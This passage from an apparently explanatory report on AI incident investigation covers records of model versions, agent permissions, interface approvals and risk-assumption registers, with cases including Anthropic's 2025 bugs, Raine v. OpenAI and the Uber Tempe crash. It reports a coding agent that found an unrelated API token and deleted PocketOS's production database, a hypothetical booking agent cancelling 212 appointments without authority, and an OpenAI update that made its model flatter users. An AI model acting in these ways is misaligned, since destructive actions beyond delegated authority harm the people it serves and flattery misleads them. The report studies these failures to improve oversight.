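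In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, but the company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect. Testing every combination of even three changes would require eight versions, including one with none of them, and each may need its own training run. Anthropic had an easier task in 2026, when it could delete one line of a system prompt at a time and repeat its tests. To allow such comparisons for a trained model, the provider has to keep the data, code and settings for each adjustment as well as the finished model.

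OpenAI began releasing its "April 25th update" on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A conversation from Monday evening could have involved either model, so an investigator would need the version recorded with that conversation.

Customers could not have reconstructed this from public information at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had not included enough detail about the changes. A deployer might have recorded that something changed on 25 April, but could not have recorded what changed or why.

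### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, the company explained why its Claude models had given worse responses in August and early September. The causes were faults in the infrastructure that ran the models:

- On 5 August, the system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first.
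- On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code.
- On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), engineers deployed new code for choosing tokens. It exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the software sometimes discarded the most probable token.

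A fourth change made the first fault much worse. On 29 August, a routine adjustment to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, increased the number of ordinary requests sent to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose on the day of the adjustment, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The company wrote that it lacked a clear way to link complaints to each of its recent changes.

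A list of changes would have given engineers four dates to check. To link an individual complaint to one of those changes, they would also have needed to know which group of servers handled the request and with what configuration, because the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms and some users saw no problem at all. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so one person might get a series of poor answers while a colleague got none.

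The compiler fault also shows the value of recording why someone made a change. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem with dropped tokens. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed their new code fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. An investigator would have little reason to examine an entry that read only "removed workaround". If the entry also gave the engineers' reason, the investigator could test whether the new code had fixed the cause.

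The uncertainty about the third date matters for the same reason. If the token-selection code went live on 26 August, any fault on 25 August must have had another cause. If both changes went live on 25 August, investigators cannot tell from the timing which one caused a fault.

### Recovering past permissions

An agent's current settings show only what it can do now. Suppose a hospital administrator removed the right to cancel without approval at 10:00 on 3 March, to prevent further damage. An investigator who looked at the settings an hour later would find an agent that needed a clerk's approval for every cancellation. To find out what it could do at 09:14, the investigator has to work forward from a known starting point:

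**Permissions at time *t* = initial permissions + every grant up to *t* − every revocation and expiry up to *t***

The hospital introduced the agent on 5 January with permission to read bookings, propose cancellations, and cancel bookings once a clerk had approved. The permission record shows one later grant, on 24 February, which let the agent cancel without approval. The record shows no revocation before the incident, but the grant was set to expire on 27 February. By these dates, the agent needed a clerk's approval on 3 March.

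The activity log contradicts this, because it shows that the permission check allowed the cancellations. The check allowed them because the right's expiry date was recorded only in the change entry. The account system had no end date, and nobody removed the right when the migration finished.

Investigators therefore need to work out both the permissions the agent should have had, based on the changes that people authorised, including the planned expiry, and those it actually had, based only on the changes that took effect in the software. At the hospital, the two lists differ by one item, which explains why no clerk had to approve the 212 cancellations. This difference does not explain why the agent mistook real bookings for duplicates. The migration may have contributed to that too, if it put the eye clinic's and fracture clinic's bookings in the same list for the first time. Investigators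 would have to check the versions of the booking data to find out.

The formula gives wrong answers if the records don't identify each grant and show the order of events. If the hospital had revoked the right on 27 February and granted it again on 2 March, subtracting all revocations from all grants would remove it altogether. Each grant needs its own identifier, so that a revocation cancels only that grant. The agent might also hold the same right both directly and through a group, so revoking one would not end the other. The records should therefore also include changes to the group's rights and membership.

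### Permission held, permission used and delegated authority

An agent holds a permission if the software would let it take a particular action, and uses that permission when it takes the action. Delegated authority is what a user has asked or allowed the agent to do on the user's behalf. Investigators need to establish which permissions the agent held, which it used and what authority it had been delegated, because an agent may be technically able to do something that nobody has asked it to do.

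From 24 February, the hospital's agent had permission to cancel bookings without approval. It used that permission at 09:14 on 3 March. Investigators should search the activity logs for other uses after 27 February, because the agent may have wrongly cancelled smaller groups of bookings without anyone noticing.

The agent's permissions allowed the cancellations, but it had no authority to make them. The booking desk had asked it to clear duplicates for the following week. Even if the clerk who wrote the request meant "cancel them all now", the hospital's procedure required a clerk to approve each cancellation, and the clerk could not waive that rule for the agent. The migration did not authorise the cancellations either, because its purpose was to remove old copies of transferred bookings.

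### The PocketOS database deletion

The same distinction was central to a much-discussed case from April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor coding tool and had a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing.

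The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the production volume in a single call.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete databases. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's system accepted the agent's call as it would have accepted one from an ordinary script. The token permitted the agent to delete the volume, and it did so, but according to both Crane and Railway, nobody had told it to delete a database.

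Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed about whether a safer token had been available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that customers could choose tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab did not describe a token limited by operation, such as one that could manage domains but not delete volumes, so Crane may still be right on that point.

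The token did not belong to the agent, so a list of the rights that PocketOS had deliberately given its coding agent would not have included the right to delete the production database. The calculation of past permissions has to cover every credential the agent could reach, including those in files on a developer's machine, and record what each one allows, regardless of its intended use. It also has to go back to each credential's original grant, because that was the source of the token's power, and a log of recent changes would not have revealed it.

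Some access methods leave better evidence of delegation than others. Abdelwahab describes Railway's use of OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application limited access to their account without sharing a password. The user approves a set of permissions, which creates a record of who gave which permissions to which application. A general-purpose token identifies the account but not the person or task behind a call.

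Railway later recovered the data and changed the tool. Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway's changelog entry of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), records the extension of the 48-hour period to the API. An investigator who tested the same API call in May would have found the deletion reversible and, without that entry, might have underestimated the danger in April.

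### Proving which model version was running

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its agent's model changed between 2 and 3 March. It has its own records of permissions and settings, but its only record of the model may be the name that the provider's service returned with each response. If the provider buys the model from another company, that name is second-hand information. The hospital cannot inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the servers that ran it.

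A model's name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic was running its models on three kinds of chip, and some requests for Sonnet 4 went to misconfigured servers. A customer's log would probably have shown the same model name for those requests as for the ones handled correctly. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, so outside investigators can only assume, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, that they are testing the model that caused the harm.

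Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify a missing capability they call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They treat attestation as an open problem and do not specify a mechanism. They note that the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules point towards a need for it, but that the Act does not define a mechanism either.

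One possible design would use cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. With every response, the provider would return a signed statement containing the time and the hashes of the request, the response, the model's weights and the server configuration. The hospital would store this statement with the activity log and add the version of its booking data, which the provider might not be able to see. If the hash of the weights differed between 2 March and 3 March, the hospital could prove that the provider had reported a change without seeing the weights, and the provider could not later change its account.

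A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement could still be wrong. To verify it, an independent auditor would need access to the provider's systems, or the servers would need secure hardware that measures what they have loaded. The hashes would also have to cover enough of the system, since a hash of the model's weights alone would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler fault, which left the weights unchanged. Attestation also would not let anyone run a retired model again unless the provider had kept a copy.

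Without attestation, a deployer can still log the reported model name and the provider's identifier for every request, and ask for a contract term that requires notice of changes. It can also run the same test tasks every day and look for sudden changes in the results. Such tests may catch a large change, but a steady score is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect the problems its users were reporting. Unless the hospital has better evidence, it should describe the model version in its findings as "reported by the provider".

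## Records of how people used the system

The booking agent ended its task with the message "I have cancelled 212 duplicate bookings." The hospital's software replaced it with a notice that read "212 duplicates removed", above a single button marked "Acknowledge". The clerk on duty saw only the notice and clicked the button at 09:16.

The change of wording may have misled the clerk. The agent had removed old copies of transferred bookings during the data migration the week before, so the clerk could have thought "removed" referred to more old copies. Investigators who had only the model's output would wrongly assume that the clerk had read the word "cancelled". They also need to know what the screen displayed, what the clerk could do about it and what the clerk did.

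### Interface records

| Record | What to keep | What it could tell investigators at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Screen as displayed | Text, buttons and layout, including anything hidden until the user scrolled or clicked | Whether the clerk could see which bookings the agent had chosen |
| Warnings | Wording, time of display and how the user closed them | Whether anything marked 212 as an unusual number |
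| Approvals and rejections | The request, the answer, the login and the time | Whether anyone agreed to the cancellations beforehand |
| Edits | The agent's proposal and the user's version | Whether clerks usually took some bookings off the list |
| Overrides | The agent's advice, what the user did instead and the reason given | Whether staff had already learned to distrust the agent |
| Time taken to decide | Time of display and time of response | Whether the clerk could have read the list |
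| Complaints | The original words, the time and the task concerned | When the first patient or colleague noticed a problem |
| Later corrections | What staff restored or changed, and when | Which cancellations were wrong, and how long the error lasted |

A screenshot is the simplest record of a display, but screenshots of a booking system contain patients' details. The hospital could instead record the interface version and the data displayed, then rebuild the screen later. This works only if someone keeps the old interface code. If the supplier redesigns the notice and discards the earlier version, the hospital will have a record of the user's click but won't be able to reconstruct the screen the user saw.

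The software should log what it displays as well as what people click. If the log contains only clicks, investigators cannot distinguish a clerk who ignored a warning from one who never received it. Even a record that the software displayed a warning doesn't prove that the clerk saw it, because the warning may have opened in a browser tab the clerk wasn't looking at.

Corrections provide an independent check on the agent's work. When staff restore booking 60954, they establish that at least one of the supposed duplicates was a genuine booking. But a cancellation may be wrong even if nobody restores the booking, because the patient may not have found out yet or may have given up and gone elsewhere.

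### Approval and acknowledgement

On 3 March the agent was still allowed to cancel without approval, and the interface log for that morning contains no approval request. A clerk's review therefore does not explain the forty seconds before the cancellations.

An approval is informed only if the person is asked before the action and sees enough to judge it. In this case, the clerk needed to see the two bookings in each pair, with their clinics and patients' names. The person also needs time to look, the authority to decide, and a way to refuse that actually stops the agent. Investigators can check most of these conditions against records. The activity log shows the order of events, the interface record shows what information and buttons the clerk had, and the hospital's procedures show what the clerk had the authority to decide.

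The clerk's click at 09:16 is not evidence of consent, however the database labels it. The agent had cancelled the 212 appointments two minutes earlier, the notice did not list them, and the clerk had no button for refusing.

If the software stores every button press in a field called `user_confirmed`, the record can show "yes" beside a clerk's name when the clerk only closed a message. A manager who searches the field after an incident may then conclude that the approval step worked. The field needs separate values for approving a proposed action, acknowledging a completed one and closing a message, and each entry should point to the exact text shown on the screen.

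The acknowledgement does show that the notice had reached a session under the clerk's login by 09:16, when staff might still have been able to restore the bookings before the system offered the slots to other patients. It does not prove that the clerk understood the notice or was even at the keyboard, since booking desks often share computers.

A person can approve a request without reading it. Reading 212 bookings at two seconds each takes just over seven minutes. If the hospital had displayed a proper request at 09:14 and the clerk had clicked "Approve all" at 09:16, the times alone would show that nobody had read every entry. A longer interval would be less conclusive, because the clerk might have spent it on the telephone.

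### What override logs show about over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one should have rejected it. People who supervise a system that is usually right may stop checking it closely, a concern raised about the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash. After an incident, investigators may want to know whether the clerk involved, or the whole booking desk, had stopped checking the system's output closely.

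Investigators cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether reviewers caught the system's mistakes. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong, and each accepts 950. One clerk could reject exactly the 50 wrong proposals, while the other rejects 50 correct ones and accepts every wrong one. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, so investigators need to know which proposals were wrong to tell the clerks apart.

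*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both the use and the limits of such logs. The study tested a tool that checked clinicians' notes and decisions at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool displayed a red alert when it detected a potentially serious problem, but clinicians were free to disagree. The study compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, some with clinicians who had the tool and some with clinicians who did not. For clinicians without the tool, the software still generated alerts but did not display them.

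This design let the researchers count how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. About 20% did when clinicians could see the alerts and about 40% did when they could not, which is good evidence that clinicians responded to the alerts. These figures do not show whether clinicians were right to respond, because they might clear an alert by correcting a mistake, adding a missing note, or giving in to bad advice, and might leave one red through carelessness or sound judgement.

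The log could not show whether care had improved, so independent physicians rated a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research. The results suggest that following the alerts helped on average, but clinicians may still have relied too much on the tool in cases where it was wrong.

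The hospital could do something similar on a small scale by checking a random sample of past proposals against the clinics' own registers and counting how often clerks had approved the wrong ones. Logs would still miss some of what happened. A clerk who distrusted the agent might have stopped using it and cancelled bookings by hand, which would leave no record of an override. Unless clerks recorded their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, nobody could tell whether the proposal had changed it.

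### Evidence that only users or deployers hold

Some of the evidence never reaches the provider. The booking agent's supplier has no copy of the hospital's staff guidance and no record of the clerk's browser settings, which might have blocked pop-up warnings. Patients hold the text messages that show whether they were told about their cancelled appointments.

Deployers also lack some information about how people use the system. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers may be unable to adequately monitor the context that users supply. If a clerk had pasted part of a colleague's spreadsheet into the agent's request box, the log might hold the pasted text, but the file, its author's name and the columns the clerk left out would exist only on the clerk's computer.

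The following often have to come from the user or the deployer:

- **Account settings.** These include whether memory was on, which other accounts the agent could use and whether the user had changed a default. The provider may store the current setting without its history.
- **Browser state.** Open tabs, saved logins, extensions and accepted permissions can all affect what an agent running in a browser encounters.
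- **Local files.** An agent that works on someone's own machine may read and alter files that the provider never receives. The machine's own system logs may be the best record of what changed.

A user can link this evidence to the provider's records by including the conversation identifier in a complaint. Support staff can then find the right log entries, the model version and any filter decisions without asking the user to retype what happened. This works only if the provider still has the conversation, and the identifier does not show who was typing.

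A voluntary diagnostic report can provide records from the user's device. At the user's request, the software gathers the relevant settings, version numbers and recent errors and sends them with the identifier. Users should be able to see the contents before sending them, since browser history and file names can reveal a lot about a person. Ezell and colleagues cite this sensitivity as one reason public incident records lack such material.

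The report describes the computer as it was when the user sent the report. If the clerk updated the browser after the incident but before sending the report, it would list the wrong version. Users can also leave things out, by choice or by accident, so investigators should compare the report with the provider's log wherever the two overlap.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Both sides in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, rely heavily on records of the same months of his conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The *Complaint* (2025), which his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed in San Francisco on 26 August, alleges that defects in ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI denies this.

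The family found the conversations by searching their son's devices after he died. According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's role would otherwise "have remained hidden forever". OpenAI had its own records, but without that search nobody outside the company would have known to ask for them. Any record made at the time of how OpenAI's filters classified the conversations would be with the company, not on the devices.

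The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores content for several kinds of risk, examined every message and image. It reports that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

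If these figures come from logs that OpenAI made at the time, they are strong evidence that its software had detected a worsening pattern. The complaint says that OpenAI's "own systems recorded" them, but its account of the scores does not explain how the plaintiffs obtained them. OpenAI also offers moderation as a service to outside developers, so someone could have run the saved messages through it later. Scores produced that way, perhaps by a newer version of the software, would not show what it had detected during the conversations.

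For each automated flag, investigators need the original entry, including its time, the classifier version, the threshold that applied and what the system did next. They also need to know whether any employee saw the flag, because software generates flags automatically and a company can store thousands that nobody reads.

The individual scores also need careful interpretation. According to the complaint's figures, 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or lower. An image from the last day scored 0%, though the family considers it plainly alarming. The family cites the flags as evidence that OpenAI's systems detected the danger, and the 0% score as evidence that they missed it. Both can be true, because a filter that examines one item at a time may miss a danger that is obvious from the rest of the conversation.

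According to the complaint, OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations, and such an analysis "would have revealed" warning signs. This wording does not establish that OpenAI ran the analysis on the account, so investigators would have to find out whether it did.

The case also involves account data. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default, that the teenager left it on, and that the feature had stored his age. A dated copy of the memory could show when the system first held his age, and the assembled inputs could show whether the model received it in later conversations.

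OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's position that a "full reading" of the teenager's chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers say he disguised his intentions to get past warnings, and that the family disputes the company's account.

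The count of more than 100 referrals has the same weakness as the count of flags. The original complaint alleges that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to replies that also gave harmful information. Such a reply would still be counted as a referral, so a court would need to see each one in full, with the messages around it. The conversations can establish what he told ChatGPT about earlier risk factors, but medical records and the people who knew him would be better evidence of whether he had them.

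Each side also accuses, or nearly accuses, the other of leaving things out. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI states that the original complaint quoted selected portions that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Outsiders cannot check either side's selection without the full transcripts.

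Even a complete transcript would not settle the family's newer claim. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the amended complaint of October 2025 alleges intentional misconduct, where the first had alleged reckless indifference, and that it also alleges OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in the months before the death. Evidence of intent would have to come from the company's internal records of who changed the safeguards and what they knew.

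On 3 February 2026, the order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) granted a request to coordinate the case with 11 others. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. Until a coordination trial judge was appointed, the judge paused all 12 cases and barred new motions over evidence, although the parties still had to discuss existing disagreements about evidence in good faith. The lawyers who sought coordination argued that the cases involved the same product and even the same version, and they expected to examine terabytes of stored data.

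*Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, which is helping to represent families, confirms that the coordinated cases are in San Francisco. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that families there did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The competing accounts of Adam Raine's conversations remain allegations and denials.

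## Registers of risk assumptions

In January, the hospital's managers judged it safe to give the booking agent access to live appointments because they assumed a clerk would approve every cancellation. On 3 March, no clerk approved any of the 212 cancellations. Investigators need a record of the managers' assumption to find out why it was made and who was supposed to check it.

A risk-assumption register records what had to be true for each risk rating to hold. For example, an ordinary list of risks might contain the line "agent cancels a genuine booking: unlikely". The register would add that this rating assumes a clerk looks at each proposal first. If clerks stop looking, the rating is wrong, but nobody could tell that from the list of risks.

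### Risk registers, hazard logs and safety cases

The term "register of risk assumptions" is not standardised, and such registers have no agreed format. Sidhu and colleagues cite the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when they mention them. An organisation can, however, assemble a register from older kinds of document.

A risk register, common in project management, lists possible problems with their likelihood, severity and owner. A hazard log tracks each hazard over time. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for software suppliers, calls for a log that traces every hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some steps in the argument are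 assumptions, such as "wrong proposals do not reach patients, because a clerk reviews them". A risk-assumption register records each of these assumptions with an owner, a history and a check.

Assumptions are easy to lose in the older documents. The NHS hazard log template has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls". *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a firm that trains clinical safety staff, reports that people interpret these columns in many different ways. One manager at the hospital might rate the risk of a wrong cancellation as if no clerk were there, while another might count the clerk as an existing control and give a lower rating. Only the lower rating depends on the clerk, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone which method the manager used.

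### The hospital's entry

The hospital did keep a register. The middle column below shows the register's entry for the clerk's check, and the right-hand column shows a version that someone could have tested.

| Field | The hospital's entry | A testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A clerk approves every cancellation | The agent cannot cancel a booking until a clerk has approved that cancellation |
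| Why managers believed it | The software required approval when the agent went live on 5 January | The same, with the test results attached |
| Controls that depend on it | Check for false duplicates | Check for false duplicates; there is no other |
| Owner | Outpatient manager | Outpatient manager |
| Measurement that would show it false | None | Daily comparison of the agent's actual and authorised rights; hourly count of cancellations without an earlier approval |
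| Threshold | None | One unauthorised right or one unapproved cancellation |
| Last review | 5 January; next due in June | 5 January; next due in June or at any change of permissions, whichever comes first |
| Required response | None | Suspend the agent's access to `cancel_bookings` and telephone the owner |

This assumption became false when the agent, using the temporary permission of 24 February, first removed the old copy of a transferred booking. The outpatient manager owned the assumption and had approved the permission. But the change entry had no field for affected assumptions and the register contained nothing about permissions, so the manager had no prompt in either document to connect the two. The assumption stayed false after 27 February, when the permission should have ended, and on 3 March the next review was still three months away.

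A count of unapproved cancellations would have set off an alarm on 24 February, but the manager expected such cancellations then and would probably have added an exception until the 27th. If the agent then made no more for a few days, the next alarm would have come on 3 March, after the harm. The daily comparison of rights, however, would have revealed the leftover permission on 28 February.

### Four questions about a failed assumption

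For any assumption that failed, investigators can ask whether anyone recorded it, whether it was reasonable, whether anyone checked it, and whether anyone acted when it failed.

The record has to predate the incident, for the same reason a specification does. An organisation may also have relied on assumptions that nobody wrote down, and investigators can infer these from the design. For example, the booking agent's way of spotting duplicates was safe only if each patient number belonged to one person, and the hospital's register did not list that assumption.

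Whether it was reasonable to rely on an assumption depends on what people knew at the time. In January the software enforced approval, so the managers had good grounds for relying on the assumption. From 24 February the assumption's owner had information that contradicted it.

To establish whether anyone checked an assumption, investigators need the results of the checks, including those that found no problem, because a review date shows only that someone planned a check. Whether anyone acted depends partly on what warnings people received, which the escalation records cover.

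The two problems need different fixes. The hospital had recorded a reasonable assumption about its clerks but failed to check it, so a longer register would not have helped. The register had no entry for patient numbers and needed one.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving software was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, had unusually full records of both the car and the company. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the central assumption that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and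 take control in time.

That sentence combines two beliefs that the evidence lets us assess separately. The first is that an attentive person could have acted in time. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood near the site with a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated from the sight lines and braking tests that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

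The other belief, that the operator would be attentive, was false that night. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

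Several design decisions made the car more dependent on the operator. The NTSB describes only the belief that the operator would be attentive as an assumption. The other assumptions in this table are implicit in the decisions it examined.

| Assumption | Related decision | Records that exposed the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One operator can watch the road and also make notes on the system | Uber removed the second operator in autumn 2017 | In-car video, phone and tablet records |
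| The operator will act while the software holds back from braking | The software gave no alert when it began to hold back | The driving software's log |
| The car is safe enough without Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving | Volvo's simulations |
| The software need not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | It gave such pedestrians no goal of crossing the road | The software's log, operator training and interviews |

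According to the log, Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. Uber also limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, although police calculated that the car could slow at about 9 on that road. If braking at the limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

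Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movements each time the classification changed. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and suppressed braking for the next second. With 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

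Uber disabled Volvo's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, however, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results are probably optimistic. They still show that Uber had removed a safeguard that might have prevented the collision when the operator did not.

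The decision about pedestrians is harder to defend. Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, yet another part of the company had left them out of the software. A register with a column for dependent controls could have revealed this mismatch and how many safeguards relied on one person's attention.

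Uber could check that attention on video, but its managers rarely did. The company kept records of the infractions they found but could not document how often they had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Without the number of checks, Uber could not work out how often they found a violation. The cases would not have been representative anyway, because managers tended to check after someone had reported a possible infraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

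The 18 cases were evidence against the assumption as well as against the operators, but Uber disciplined the operators and kept using one per car. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and are less likely to notice its failures when failures are rare. That research suggests Uber's assumption would have become less reliable as its software improved.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Without the company's records, investigators could have explained the operator's distraction but not why no other safeguard compensated for it.

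### What standards and companies ask for

Standards already cover much of what a register needs, though in separate places. Under NIST's voluntary 2023 framework, organisations document their assumptions about a system's purposes, uses and risks and plan how to monitor it after deployment, but the framework does not tie each assumption to a particular measurement. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and to keep the results. The hospital could have formally complied and still missed its problem if nobody considered a three-day permission a significant change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach, which is a looser commitment than certification.

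In England, two NHS standards require clinical risk management for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are 4.2 for DCB0129 and 3.2 for DCB0160, both from 2018. The manufacturer produces a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, and the hospital has to assess the risks of its own deployment. If both did this work for the booking agent, investigators could compare what the manufacturer expected of the clerks with what the hospital had arranged.

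Health and care bodies must "have regard to" these standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Recent legislation, however, allows future versions to be binding. Every NHS England focus group in 2025 identified gaps in coverage, including AI governance, and participants wanted stronger monitoring after implementation. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, comes closest to a live register. Its first edition appeared in 2020, after the Tempe crash. It requires a safety case supported by safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each linked to a claim in the case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false and the organisation has to reconsider it. Uber might have claimed that operators watch the road, and could have used camera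 data to measure the share of driving time they spent looking elsewhere.

Frontier AI developers have started to use safety cases too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases alongside a review at each stage between research and public release. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

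A provider's safety case covers only what the provider knows. The provider might assume that customers keep a person in charge of irreversible actions, but only the hospital using the system could know whether a clerk was still approving cancellations on 3 March.

### Risks that developers leave out

A deployer that starts its register from the provider's documentation will often find little information about risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the Hugging Face platform. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections contained no substantive risk information, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. Only roughly 2% of all the cards therefore had substantive risk information, and in many of these the text was copied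 from another card.

The researchers then compared the risks developers mentioned with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database:

| Category | Share of risks developers mentioned | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

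Developers were fairly good at anticipating failures of the model itself and much worse at anticipating what people would do with it. The figures need some care, because the right-hand column reflects the harms that attract publicity, and the two columns concern different systems, since most models on Hugging Face never feature in a reported incident. Some of the gap is also unavoidable, because whoever writes a model card may have no idea who will use the model. The deployer still has to fill this gap, because assumptions about clerks, safety drivers and other users are the ones a provider is least likely to have written down.

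The wording of the cards also matters. Rao and colleagues found some entries too vague for any measurement to disprove, such as "makes mistakes". Others were precise enough to use, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens. A deployer can turn that warning into an assumption that no input exceeds 128 tokens, count the inputs that do, and decide in advance how to handle them.

### Paperwork and live measurements

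The main objection to registers is that people fill them in to satisfy an auditor and then stop reading them. The best-known evidence comes from the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a British military aircraft. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find such dangers.

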